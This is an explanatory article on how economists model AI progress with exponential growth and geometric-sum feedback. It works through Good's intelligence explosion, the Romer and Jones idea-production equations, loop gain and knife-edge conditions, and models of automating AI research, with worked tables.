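# Exponential and geometric-sum models of AI progress in economics

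## Compound growth, geometric sums and the terms used here

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly use AI systems to write and debug code, run experiments and analyse the results when building better AI systems. The improvements go into the next generation, which can do more of the same work. Progress might compound without end, or each round of help might add less than the one before, until the total levels off.

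Economists usually describe technical progress as exponential, meaning that some quantity grows by a constant percentage each year. Progress can also be modelled as a geometric sum, which starts with one improvement and adds the further improvements it makes possible, round by round. The two approaches fit together more closely than rival forecasts would, and much of the disagreement is about the size of a few numbers.

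The feedback idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Good (1959) had already made the argument in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He supposed that the first machine would cost $100 million and expected only a very short gap between having no very good machine and having a great many.

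Good gave a reason to expect a feedback loop, but did not establish how strong it would be. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object that an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if research runs short of something that AI cannot supply. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) make the outcome depend on whether the combined feedback loops overcome diminishing returns. Good also skipped a step that the philosopher David Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis" in 2010, which holds that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This thesis could easily be false, or true only for a while.

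### Exponential growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. Something that grows 10% a year goes from 100 to 110, then to 121, then to 133.1. The yearly increase gets larger because each 10% applies to a larger base. The doubling time is constant. At 10% a year, it is a little over seven years, whether the quantity is going from 100 to 200 or from one million to two million. In symbols, a quantity A grows exponentially when its rate of change is kA for some constant k. Its level at time t is then A(t) = A₀eᵏᵗ, where A₀ is the starting level, and it doubles every ln 2/k years.

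Exponential growth can be slow or fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, which means it doubles every seven months. Few things in economic history have grown nearly that fast, but the growth is still exponential as long as the doubling time stays constant.

Growth is super-exponential if the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so that the doubling time keeps shrinking. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI feedback, gives the example of a measure that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continues, the measure becomes enormous but is still finite on every date. A singularity is more extreme, because the quantity in the mathematical model goes to infinity at a finite date. People who work with such models generally expect reality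 to diverge from the equations before that date.

Other writers use these words differently, which causes confusion. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes a glossary that runs from Good's paper to the present and finds that most terms in the field appear only once. Even the popular terms vary in meaning. The economist William Nordhaus put the "Singularity" at the point where economic growth passes 20% a year, which is fast but finite. Here the word has only its mathematical sense.

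A claim that "AI progress is exponential" also means little unless it specifies the quantity that is growing. Chess programs, like human players, are rated on the Elo scale, and their ratings have risen roughly linearly over time. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of beating a given opponent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds.

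### Adding up the rounds

Suppose a laboratory permanently enlarges its research staff, and the extra people by themselves would eventually make its AI 10% better on some agreed measure. The better AI also helps with the research, which yields another 5%. If each round of feedback is half as large as the one before, the next adds 2.5%, then 1.25%, and the total approaches 20%.

The loop gain, written f, is the size of each round relative to the round before. In the example f is 0.5. The total response to a push of size 1 is the geometric sum 1 + f + f² + f³ + … Everything after the first term is f times the whole sum, so if the sum is S, then S = 1 + fS, and S = 1/(1 − f). This formula works when f is between 0 and 1. If f is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. With f = 0.5 the sum is 2, so a 10% push produces a total response of 20%. With f = 0.9 the sum is 10, and the same push produces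 a total response of 100%.

The table follows a 10% push through successive rounds, with all figures in per cent.

| Round of feedback | Gain, f = 0.5 | Total | Gain, f = 1 | Total | Gain, f = 1.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial push | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 22 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 10 | 30 | 14.4 | 36.4 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 18.8 | 10 | 40 | 17.3 | 53.7 |
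| 4 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 10 | 50 | 20.7 | 74.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 19.7 | 10 | 60 | 24.9 | 99.3 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 19.99 | 10 | 110 | 61.9 | 321.5 |
| Eventual total | | 20 | | no limit | | no limit |

At f = 0.5, the feedback adds little more after five rounds. At f = 1, every round adds the same 10 points to the total. Each round adds more than the one before only if f is greater than 1.

The eventual total is very sensitive to f when f is close to 1. Moving f from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the total from 20% to about 22%, whereas moving it from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the total from 100% to 200%. The sum also approaches its limit more slowly when f is close to 1. At f = 0.9, six rounds of feedback bring the total only about halfway to its limit. Because measurements of AI capability are rough, someone observing those six rounds could easily mistake the process for one with no limit.

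The table simplifies by adding percentages together, which is accurate enough for small gains. If each gain instead multiplies the level reached in earlier rounds, the 10% push produces a total gain of 21% rather than 20% when f is 0.5, and about 159% rather than 100% when f is 0.9. Strictly speaking, the geometric sum applies to the logarithm of the quantity. The dividing line is f = 1 either way.

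"Geometric-sum model" is a descriptive label, not a standard term in growth economics. Other fields have their own terms for the same arithmetic. Macroeconomists speak of the multiplier. If people spend 80 cents of every extra dollar they receive, and the recipients do the same, one dollar of new spending produces five dollars of income in total. Engineers speak of loop gain. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker, the sound dies away if the gain is below 1 and builds to a howl if it is above 1. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adapts this idea to AI with a "recursive reproduction number", which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder.

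These names do not all refer to the same number. A multiplier is the whole sum, 1/(1 − f), while a loop gain or a reproduction number corresponds to f. With a multiplier of 2, feedback doubles the effect of a push and then stops, but with a reproduction number of 2, every round is twice the size of the last.

### A path and a response

An exponential curve shows how large a quantity is in each year, while a geometric sum gives the total effect of one lasting change once all the feedback from it has arrived. The table above lists rounds without dates, and its totals would be the same whether a round took a week or two years.

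Both descriptions can therefore hold for the same process. Suppose that growing research staffs and new chips give AI a new push each year, worth 10% before any feedback, and that f is 0.5. Each push eventually produces a total improvement of about 20%. Once the process settles, the late rounds from old pushes arrive alongside the early rounds from new ones, and AI improves by about 20% a year, which is exponential growth even though the feedback is well below 1.

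When the pushes stop, the percentage growth rate falls towards zero if f is below 1. AI can still keep improving at an ever slower percentage rate, but the response to any given push levels off. If f is above 1, growth speeds up without outside help, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. If f is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. Feedback alone therefore produces an exponential path only when f = 1. There is no obvious reason why f should be exactly 1 in the real world or stay there, because it can change as research progresses.

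The speed of progress is a poor guide to the strength of the feedback. In Burtsev's model, plenty of money, chips and researchers can produce rapid progress while the reproduction number is below 1, and a system that has just crossed 1 may at first look like any other acceleration. Weak feedback can still have a large effect. In one of Burtsev's simulations, the reproduction number stays below 1 throughout, but feedback brings forward an illustrative threshold for human-level AI by nearly three years, from year 24 to year 21, and a threshold for superintelligence by about 22 years, from year 96 to year 74. The effect on the later threshold is larger because even damped feedback has more time to accumulate over a longer stretch of progress. Burtsev chose the settings to show how the mechanism works, and existing data do not determine them, so the dates are not forecasts.

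### The links in the loop

Economists estimate f for AI research by following the loop one step at a time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the simplest version. Once AI can do all of AI research, better algorithms let a laboratory run more AI researchers on its existing chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms.

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. If a result that took a thousand chips last year takes five hundred this year, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues offer one simple measure, based on the computing power needed to train a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that requirement 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. This measure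 avoids the difficulty with the chess ratings, because halving the computing power needed means the same thing on any scale. It doesn't show how much more an AI can do when its algorithms are twice as efficient.

Research effort, written R, is everything that goes into finding better algorithms: human researchers, AI researchers and the computing power for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest went on experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Combining all the inputs into one number assumes that extra effort improves algorithms equally whether it comes from a person, an AI or more computing power. This assumption lets economists use the record of human researchers to predict what AI researchers will achieve, but it could be wrong,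 for instance if AI turns out to be good at carrying out experiments and poor at choosing them.

Some of this effort comes from inputs outside the loop, such as human researchers and purchased chips. Economists call these inputs exogenous, meaning that their growth in the model does not depend on AI progress. Which inputs count as exogenous is partly a modelling choice. For example, better AI earns revenue that buys more chips, and a model that includes this feedback places chips inside the loop. Whether AI research is found to sustain its own acceleration therefore depends on which inputs the modeller treats as exogenous.

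The strength of each link is measured by an elasticity. This is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else held constant. If 10% more effort yields 4% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to effort is about 0.4. Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose that a 10% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI useful enough to add 5% to research effort, an elasticity of 0.5, and that a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency by 1%. The original 10% rise in efficiency then leads to a further 5% rise, so f is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the first case in the table. If 1% more effort eventually raised efficiency by 2% instead, f would be 1 and the total would have no limit.

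Cunningham and colleagues split the first of those links in two, from algorithms to AI capabilities and from capabilities to research effort, and use "loop gain" for those two steps only. Here f covers the whole loop, including what the extra research effort achieves. In Epoch AI's simplest case, where AI does all the research and experiments need no extra chips, 10% better algorithms mean 10% more research effort, so the first elasticity is 1 and f depends only on the second. Economists call this second elasticity the return to research, r. It is the percentage rise in algorithmic efficiency that a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually brings. An equation for the growth of ideas that Charles Jones published in 1995 gave economists a way to think about r long before anyone applied it to AI.

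## How growth economists get exponential AI progress

Jones published that equation to fix a flaw in earlier models of economic growth. The models before and after it produce exponential growth for different reasons. In all of them, A stands for the technology of a whole economy, meaning how much people can produce with given amounts of labour and equipment. Economists studying AI later used A to stand for algorithmic efficiency instead.

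### Solow: growth from outside

In Robert Solow's 1956 model, output depends on technology A, capital K (machines, buildings and other equipment) and labour L. A common version sets output at Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α), where α is about one third. People save a constant share of their income, and the savings pay for new capital. Each addition to capital raises output by less than the one before, so saving alone cannot keep output per person growing. Only improvements in A can do that, and Solow assumed that A improves at a constant rate. Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) describes Solow's technology as a public input from outside the model that every firm may use and nobody is paid for.

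Even this model contains a geometric sum. A 1% improvement in technology, A, raises output by 1%. Savings rise with output and eventually build 1% more capital, which adds another third of a per cent to output, and so on. Each increase is α (here one third) times the previous one, so the total is 1/(1 − α) per cent, or 1.5%. If A improves 1.4% a year, output per person grows 2.1%. The feedback speeds up exponential growth but would die out if A stopped improving.

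Some forecasts of AI's economic effects still assume how AI will progress. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, start from three paths for AI capabilities up to 2030 and work out what each would do to output, wages and unemployment. On the most modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030. Assuming the path is a sensible way to study the consequences of AI progress, but it cannot show whether that progress will be exponential.

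### Romer: ideas in proportion to ideas

Paul Romer wanted a growth model in which technology comes from people who do research in the hope of profit. His argument relies on the fact that any number of people can use the same idea at once. Suppose 10,000 hours of engineering produce a design for a 20-megabyte disk drive, and a factory uses it to make two trillion megabytes of storage a year. A second factory doubles the output without any new design work. If the firm also doubles the engineering and gets a 30-megabyte design, its two factories make six trillion megabytes a year, so doubling every input triples the output. An AI laboratory can likewise run a better training algorithm on every chip it owns.

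Romer also assumed that researchers build on everything already discovered. An engineer today may have no more years of education than one who worked a century ago, but gets more done because of what others learned in between. If R is the amount of research effort, Romer's equation for new ideas is

dA/dt = δ·R·A

where δ measures how productive researchers are. Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δR. A constant research force therefore produces constant percentage growth for ever, and a larger one produces faster growth.

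The exponential comes from the last A in the equation. If twice as much knowledge made researchers less than twice as productive, growth would slow. Romer acknowledged that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose the proportional form partly because it made the algebra easier and partly because he saw no evidence in recent history that research opportunities were running out. Output per hour worked in the United States had risen tenfold in a hundred years, or about 2.3% a year.

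### Jones: growth from growing effort

Romer's equation makes growth proportional to research effort, R. The number of scientists and engineers doing research and development in the United States grew more than fivefold in the decades after the early 1950s, so an economy that began at 2% growth a year should have reached 10%. But Jones (1995) points out in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* that US growth rates show no large, lasting changes. Either the things that drive growth have not changed much, or their changes have happened to cancel out.

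In a second paper the same year, Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, modified Romer's model to fit this record. The new equation is

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

This equation adds two parameters to Romer's. The first, λ, is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas, because researchers duplicate or get in the way of each other's work. The second, β, is greater than 0 and allows for ideas getting harder to find as people use up the easy ones. Setting λ to 1 and β to 0 gives Romer's equation.

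To find the conditions for steady growth, divide both sides by A. The growth rate of technology is then δ·R^λ/A^β. It stays constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research effort, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of technology. Setting them equal gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R

On the balanced growth path, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 1.5, then λ/β is 0.5, and research effort growing 4% a year makes technology grow 2% a year.

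An economy that starts away from the path moves towards it. If technology is growing faster than 2%, ideas get harder to find more quickly than extra researchers can make up for, and growth slows. If it is growing more slowly, the extra researchers more than make up for the difficulty, and growth picks up. So exponential growth does not require an exact value of β, but it does require research effort to keep growing. If effort stops growing in the example, technology still improves, but its growth rate halves to 1% after about 33 years and falls to 0.5% after a century. By then technology has improved about 2.5-fold, compared with more than sevenfold if growth had stayed at 2%.

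In Romer's equation, technology compounds by itself, and people outside economics sometimes suppose that economists' exponential forecasts, including those for AI, rest on this assumption. In Jones's equation, each further percentage gain in technology is harder to achieve than the last, and an ever larger research effort makes up for it. In *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones likewise summarises later work with three colleagues as showing that exponential growth results from large increases in research effort that offset falling research productivity. Economists call models like Jones's semi-endogenous because research inside the model produces the growth, but something outside it, usually population growth, sets the long-run rate.

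An AI laboratory can expand its research effort much faster than a population grows, by hiring people from other work and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore start with Jones's equation and let A stand for algorithmic efficiency. If research effort doubled every year and λ/β were 0.5, efficiency would grow about 41% a year, even without AI helping with the research. That growth rate would last only as long as research effort kept doubling every year.

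The need for growing effort also makes economists such as Jones less optimistic than an exponential curve might suggest. Jones argues that US growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years because people got more education, the economy made better use of talent, and a rising share of workers went into research. None of these trends can continue forever. Birth rates in rich countries are below the level that keeps a population constant, and in standard models, living standards stagnate when the population shrinks instead of growing exponentially.

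### The knife-edge

With outside inputs held fixed, Romer's and Jones's equations both have the form dA/dt = k·A^p, where the rate of improvement is proportional to a power of the level already reached. Growth is exponential only if p = 1. If p is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, while if p is above 1, it rises and A becomes infinite in finite time. Economists call p = 1 a knife-edge case because even the slightest departure from it eventually produces a different kind of growth.

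Suppose AI does some of the research, and 1% better technology adds e% to research effort. Research effort then varies as A^e, and Jones's equation becomes a power law with p = 1 − β + λe. The knife-edge case, p = 1, again occurs exactly when the loop gain, f = e × λ/β, equals 1.

When p is close to 1, growth can take a long time to speed up or slow down noticeably. In an economy growing 2% a year, p = 1.1 puts the singularity 500 years away, and growth rises only to 2.2% after 50 years. With p = 0.9, growth slips to 1.8% after 50 years and takes 500 years to fall to 1%. Ordinary ups and downs in the economy could hide either trend for decades, so a long stretch of steady growth is weak evidence that p is exactly 1. Either trend shows up sooner when growth starts out faster. One measure of algorithmic efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year. Starting from that rate, with p = 1.1 and all outside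 inputs fixed, the singularity would be about 11 years away.

One weakness of the argument is that nobody has shown that the true relationship is a power law. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers dA/dt = A·log A, which could arise if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers rose. A then grows faster than any exponential but remains finite on every date. An exact exponential still requires the rate of improvement to stay proportional to A.

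### Level effects and growth effects

The two equations also give different results when a country or company permanently raises its research effort by 10%. In Romer's model, the growth rate rises by 10% for good, from 2% to 2.2% a year, so the gap between the new path and the old one widens without limit. Economists call this a growth effect.

In Jones's model, growth also speeds up at first. But the extra discoveries make further ideas harder to find, and growth falls back to its old rate. Technology stays a fixed percentage higher than it would have been, which is called a level effect. On the balanced growth path, A is proportional to R^(λ/β), so a lasting 1% rise in effort eventually raises technology by about λ/β per cent. The ratio λ/β is therefore the return to research, r.

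The table compares the two models for an economy that starts at 2% growth. In the Jones column, λ is 0.75, β is 1.5, and research effort keeps growing 4% a year from its new, higher starting point.

| Years after the 10% rise | Romer: growth per year | Romer: gain over old path | Jones: growth per year | Jones: gain over old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 0% | 2.15% | 0% |
| 25 | 2.2% | 5.1% | 2.07% | 2.6% |
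| 50 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 2.03% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 22% | 2.01% | 4.6% |
| 200 | 2.2% | 49% | 2.00% | 4.9% |

Level effects can take decades to arrive, and a series of them can look like steady growth. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) argues that the US economy is far from its balanced growth path because education and the share of people in research have both been rising. Jones and John Fernald later estimated that up to 75% of growth over the preceding 50 years came from such temporary forces. AI could produce the same pattern if each new model gave researchers a one-off boost.

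### Automating research a little at a time

Aghion, Jones and Jones model that possibility in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017. They treat AI as the latest stage in some 200 years of automation, after steam, electricity and computer chips. In their model, research consists of many tasks, and machines do the automated ones while people do the rest. The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one cannot easily make up for too little of another, so the slowest tasks limit the pace of research as a whole.

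If 100 researchers are spread evenly over 100 tasks, each task has one person. When machines take over half the tasks, each remaining task can have two people. With 90 tasks automated, each can have ten, and with 99 automated, all 100 researchers can work on the last. If machines take over 10% of the remaining tasks each year, the number of people per remaining task rises about 11% a year, even though the number of researchers stays fixed. If every discovery needs all the tasks in fixed proportions and machines are plentiful, effective research effort rises at the same rate, or faster if the proportions are more flexible. With λ/β at 0.5, technology then grows more than 5% a year.

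Steady automation can replace population growth as the source of exponential growth. The share of tasks automated approaches 100% without reaching it. A single burst of automation produces only a level effect, as long as the tasks are complements and β is above 0.

Aghion and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the production of goods. In one of their simulations, a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year, and the economy settles into steady growth. Workers still receive about two thirds of all income, even though they do an ever smaller share of the tasks. Automated goods become so cheap that people spend a smaller share of their money on them, while the tasks that still need people stay expensive. William Baumol described this "cost disease" in 1967, and it can keep growth steady even during enormous technical change.

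The model shows that heavy automation is compatible with exponential growth, but it gives much less reason to expect such growth, because the exponential follows from assuming that automation removes a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that economists do not know enough to say how fast automation should proceed. They also call it a shortcoming that balanced growth requires automation to be the only kind of technical change in the production of goods. If machines also improve, as farm machinery did with the tractor, the combine harvester and then GPS tracking, growth is generally no longer balanced. In another of their simulations that includes such improvements, the growth rate keeps rising until automation stops.

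### Automating all of it

The result changes if machines take over the last research task. Research then depends on capital, which grows with output, and output grows with technology. When λ = 1, the equation for ideas becomes dA/dt = K·A^(1−β). If capital keeps pace with technology, this behaves like dA/dt = A^(2−β), a power law with p above 1 whenever β is below 1. Technology and incomes then go to infinity at a finite date. For other values of λ, they do so if λ/β exceeds 1. If λ/β is below 1, growth fades away even when research is fully automated, unless some outside input keeps growing.

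Aghion and colleagues also show that a singularity can occur without full automation. If tasks are easier to substitute for one another than in the case above, machines only need to do a large enough share of the work in research and in the production of goods. Philip Trammell found and corrected an error in their original proof of this, and in January 2026 Jones added a more elegant proof found by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

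These economists take the objections seriously. An AI may be able to master far more of the literature than any person, which would remove one reason research gets harder. But if the easy discoveries have already been made, AI would also find the remaining ones harder. Intelligence may also barely improve some essential processes. For example, the laws of thermodynamics leave power stations little room to improve. Computers became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, yet economic growth did not speed up. Jones and Christopher Tonetti have since developed this idea into a "weak links" account of past automation and future AI.

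### How far economists disagree

Trammell and Korinek's review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), puts these and many other models into a common notation. They regard the automation of production as the more reliable route to much faster growth, because machines can then build more machines without human labor. With a fixed technology, the number of machines grows exponentially. If the technology also improves, the number might double in one year and triple in the next.

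Automating research alone has less certain effects. Suppose population grows 1% a year and λ/β is 0.5. If human researchers are a constant share of the population, technology grows 0.5% a year. If capital takes over the research, research effort grows with both population and technology, and the balanced growth rate becomes 1% a year. The rate doubles because the loop gain is now λ/β, or 0.5, and the geometric sum is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2. Growth is still exponential, and the sum determines its new rate. At λ/β = 1, the sum diverges and no balanced growth path exists.

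The table gives the main long-run cases in the review.

| Assumption | Long-run growth after AI takes over research |
|---|---|
| λ/β below 1 | Faster, at a constant rate |
| λ/β equal to 1, with a growing population | The growth rate itself grows exponentially |
| λ/β above 1 | Singularity |
| Extra researchers working in parallel eventually stop helping | Faster at most up to a ceiling |
| New inventions quickly destroy the profits from old ones | Faster or slower |
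| AI also takes over production | Usually a singularity |

The two cases before the last row come from economists who doubt that a lack of researchers is holding back growth. If research consists largely of experiments that must be done in sequence, a million more AI researchers may soon have nothing useful to do. And if inventions replace each other too quickly, firms cannot recoup their research spending, so they spend less. Trammell and Korinek note that economists can use historical data to estimate λ/β, but not to tell whether λ and β are both large or both small. Economists could therefore agree on the ratio and still disagree about what a sudden, large increase in AI researchers would achieve.

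AI might also change the parameters. A lab can copy its best AI researcher, whereas a growing human research force has to draw on less able people. The lab can also build larger AI systems instead of more of them, which may reduce the duplication that keeps λ below 1.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, find that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year, if AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth by the end of the century at about even, citing regulation and production bottlenecks among the main reasons for doubt. Most economic forecasts have left out explosive growth because they assume that people remain necessary and that their number grows slowly. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive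 growth*, say that economists long treated explosive growth as a curiosity at the edge of the field, but that this is now changing.

### Steady growth and the very long run

The best argument for expecting exponential growth is that rich countries have had it for a long time. In 1957 Nicholas Kaldor listed an approximately constant growth rate of output per person among the basic facts about industrial economies, and this largely held in later decades. Growth did not accelerate lastingly when electricity, the internal combustion engine or the computer arrived. Anyone who expects a lasting acceleration from AI has to explain why it would differ from those technologies.

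The reply is that this steadiness is recent. In 1993, Michael Kremer published a study of world population from one million BC to 1990. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts its main finding, that population growth had sped up enormously over that time, with a growth rate roughly proportional to the number of people alive. Kremer explained this with a feedback loop in which better technology fed more people, who then had more ideas.

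Jones's equation can produce the same acceleration. When most people lived near subsistence, population grew until it used up any gains from technology. If land accounts for a third of production, population must grow about 3% for each 1% improvement in technology before the shortage of land cancels the benefit, so doubling technology feeds eight times as many people. With λ/β at 0.5, the loop gain is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is above 1, so growth accelerates. Later, people in richer countries began to have fewer children, and higher incomes no longer led to larger populations. That broke the loop, and growth then depended on the slower increase in the number of researchers.

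Records of the distant past are poor, and scholars disagree about whether they show a smooth acceleration or a few separate jumps. But growth clearly accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, which is enough to show that growth rates need not stay constant. Erdil and Besiroglu see it as a point in favour of Jones's kind of model that it can explain both the early acceleration and the steadier growth of the twentieth century. They think AI could restore the old loop, since an economy can turn extra output into AI workers as it once turned extra food into people. However, an additional AI might be unable to do some parts of research that an additional person could learn.

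## Models that add up rounds of feedback

On Jones's balanced growth path, technology grows r = λ/β times as fast as research effort, whether people or machines supply the effort. When AI does some of the research, part of the growth in effort comes from earlier improvements in AI, and a few lines of algebra show how much this adds. Here A again stands for algorithmic efficiency.

### The growth rate with feedback

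Suppose that outside inputs, such as new staff and purchased chips, make research effort grow at a rate x. Suppose also that a 1% rise in A raises research effort by s%, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers or better ones. (In the knife-edge calculation, the letter e stood for this number.) If A grows at a rate g, then

growth of R = x + s·g

On a balanced growth path, g is r times the growth of R, so

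g = r·(x + s·g) = r·x + r·s·g

Moving the terms with g to one side and dividing by 1 − r·s gives

g = r·x/(1 − r·s)

The numerator, r·x, is how fast A would grow without feedback. The product r·s is the loop gain, f, so the formula multiplies r·x by the geometric sum 1/(1 − f).

If r = 1, s = 0.5 and x = 50% a year, outside inputs alone would make A grow 50% a year. That growth adds 25 percentage points to the growth of research effort, and so to the growth of A. Those 25 points add another 12.5, and so on, bringing the total growth of A to 100% a year. As a check, if A grows 100% a year, feedback adds 50 points to the growth of research effort and outside inputs add the other 50, so effort also grows 100% a year.

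These rates are continuously compounded, like the k in A₀eᵏᵗ, so a quantity growing at 50% is 65% larger after a year, and one growing at 100% is 172% larger. In the table, r is 1, x is 50%, and s varies.

| Loop gain, f | Growth of A per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17 months |
| 0.25 | 67% | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 100% | 8 months |
| 0.75 | 200% | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 500% | 7 weeks |
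| 1 or more | no constant rate | keeps shrinking |

As long as f is below 1, the path is still exponential, but feedback makes it steeper. The same curve, with a doubling time of eight months, could come from outside inputs growing 50% a year with f at 0.5, or from outside inputs growing 100% a year with no feedback.

The return to research, r, appears twice in the formula. A higher r makes outside inputs more productive and also strengthens the feedback. In the example, raising r from 1 to 1.5 while keeping s at 0.5 triples growth from 100% to 300% a year. Without feedback, the same change would raise growth only from 50% to 75%. A modest disagreement about r can therefore lead to very different estimates of the pace of AI progress.

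At f = 1, the formula divides by zero. Above 1, it gives a negative growth rate, which is meaningless for a process that is speeding up. No balanced growth path exists in either case, because the feedback always implies a higher growth rate than the one assumed. Suppose that in Jones's equation λ and β are both 1 and growth starts at 50% a year. With s = 1, the growth rate itself grows exponentially and passes 600% after five years, although A remains finite at all times. With s = 1.5, A goes to infinity after about 2.2 years. Both calculations ignore the time each round of feedback takes.

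Growth can also speed up for several years when f is below 1. Suppose AI suddenly begins to help with research, so that s jumps from 0 to 0.5 while λ and β stay at 1. Growth rises from 50% a year to 73% after two years and 92% after five, and eventually approaches 100%. During those years growth would look super-exponential, even though it is settling into a new exponential. If outside inputs stopped growing once growth had reached 100%, it would fall to 50% after two years and 10% after 18.

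### A lasting rise in research effort

The same sum gives the effect of a one-time increase in inputs. Suppose a laboratory permanently doubles its staff and chips. With r = 1 and no feedback, A eventually becomes twice what it would otherwise have been. If s is 0.5, doubling A adds about 41% to research effort, which raises A by a further 41%, and later rounds eventually bring A to four times what it would otherwise have been. In general, A is proportional to the outside inputs raised to the power r/(1 − f), which is 2 in this case. If s is 0.9, the power is 10, and doubling the outside inputs eventually multiplies A by 1,024.

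These are large level effects, so the growth rate afterwards returns to its old value.

### What s measures

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, s is 1 and f equals r. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this models a "labour explosion", in which a laboratory runs ever more AI researchers of the same quality. The model leaves out growth in the researchers' intelligence. A laboratory could also work on that, and presumably would whenever it helped more than adding researchers, so the model gives roughly a lower bound on what full automation could achieve.

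When people still do much of the research, s will usually be smaller. Cunningham and colleagues show how s could be estimated from a laboratory's spending. A laboratory that gets the most research for its money divides its budget so that the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of progress. An input's share of the budget then equals the percentage by which 1% more of that input raises research effort. If such a laboratory spends 20% of its research budget on running AI researchers, and 1% better algorithms amount to 1% more AI labour, then s is 0.2. Laboratories do not publish this share, and if they misjudge what AI work is worth, the estimate of s will be wrong.

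### Multiplying along a loop and adding across loops

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, algorithmic efficiency feeds back on itself in two ways. One is Jones's original effect, in which past discoveries make further ones easier or harder. The other is what they call the core loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps find still better algorithms. They measure each loop by multiplying the elasticities of its links, then add the results to measure the whole system.

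Suppose λ and β are both 0.6 and s is 0.5. In Jones's equation, a 1% rise in A directly raises the flow of new improvements by 1 − β, or 0.4%. The core loop adds λ·s, or 0.3%. The total is 0.7%, so the power p from the knife-edge calculation is 0.7. Because p is below 1, percentage growth slows without growth in outside inputs.

This 0.7 differs from the loop gain, although both have a threshold of 1. The direct effect falls 0.6 short of that threshold, and the core loop adds 0.3. Dividing 0.3 by 0.6 gives 0.5, which is f. Cunningham and colleagues do the same division when they turn to data, and get a product of three terms: the return to research, the response of research effort to AI capabilities, and the response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency. The product of the last two is s.

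Splitting s in this way requires a scale for AI capabilities, but the choice of scale cancels out. If a new scale doubles the percentage size of every improvement, capabilities respond twice as strongly to algorithms and research effort responds half as strongly to capabilities, so the product stays the same. This is useful because existing capability scales are partly arbitrary. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the product has been below 1 so far but is rising.

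Their condition applies only to a given moment. The elasticities can change as A grows, so a system that passes the threshold today may fall below it later. Cunningham and colleagues examine two ways an acceleration could fall short of expectations.

In the first, AI gets better at a narrow set of skills. The core loop needs only the skills that help improve algorithms, while the effect on the economy depends on broader ones. Suppose the loops add up to 1.2, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself. Suppose also that each 1% rise in efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further gains, perhaps because AI has run short of data on practical work. The total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so their growth slows while algorithmic efficiency accelerates. The narrow set would probably include other work that is easy to check, such as mathematics and much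 of programming, so even a narrow acceleration could have large effects. A narrow system might also discover a general method, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, that spreads the gains to everything else.

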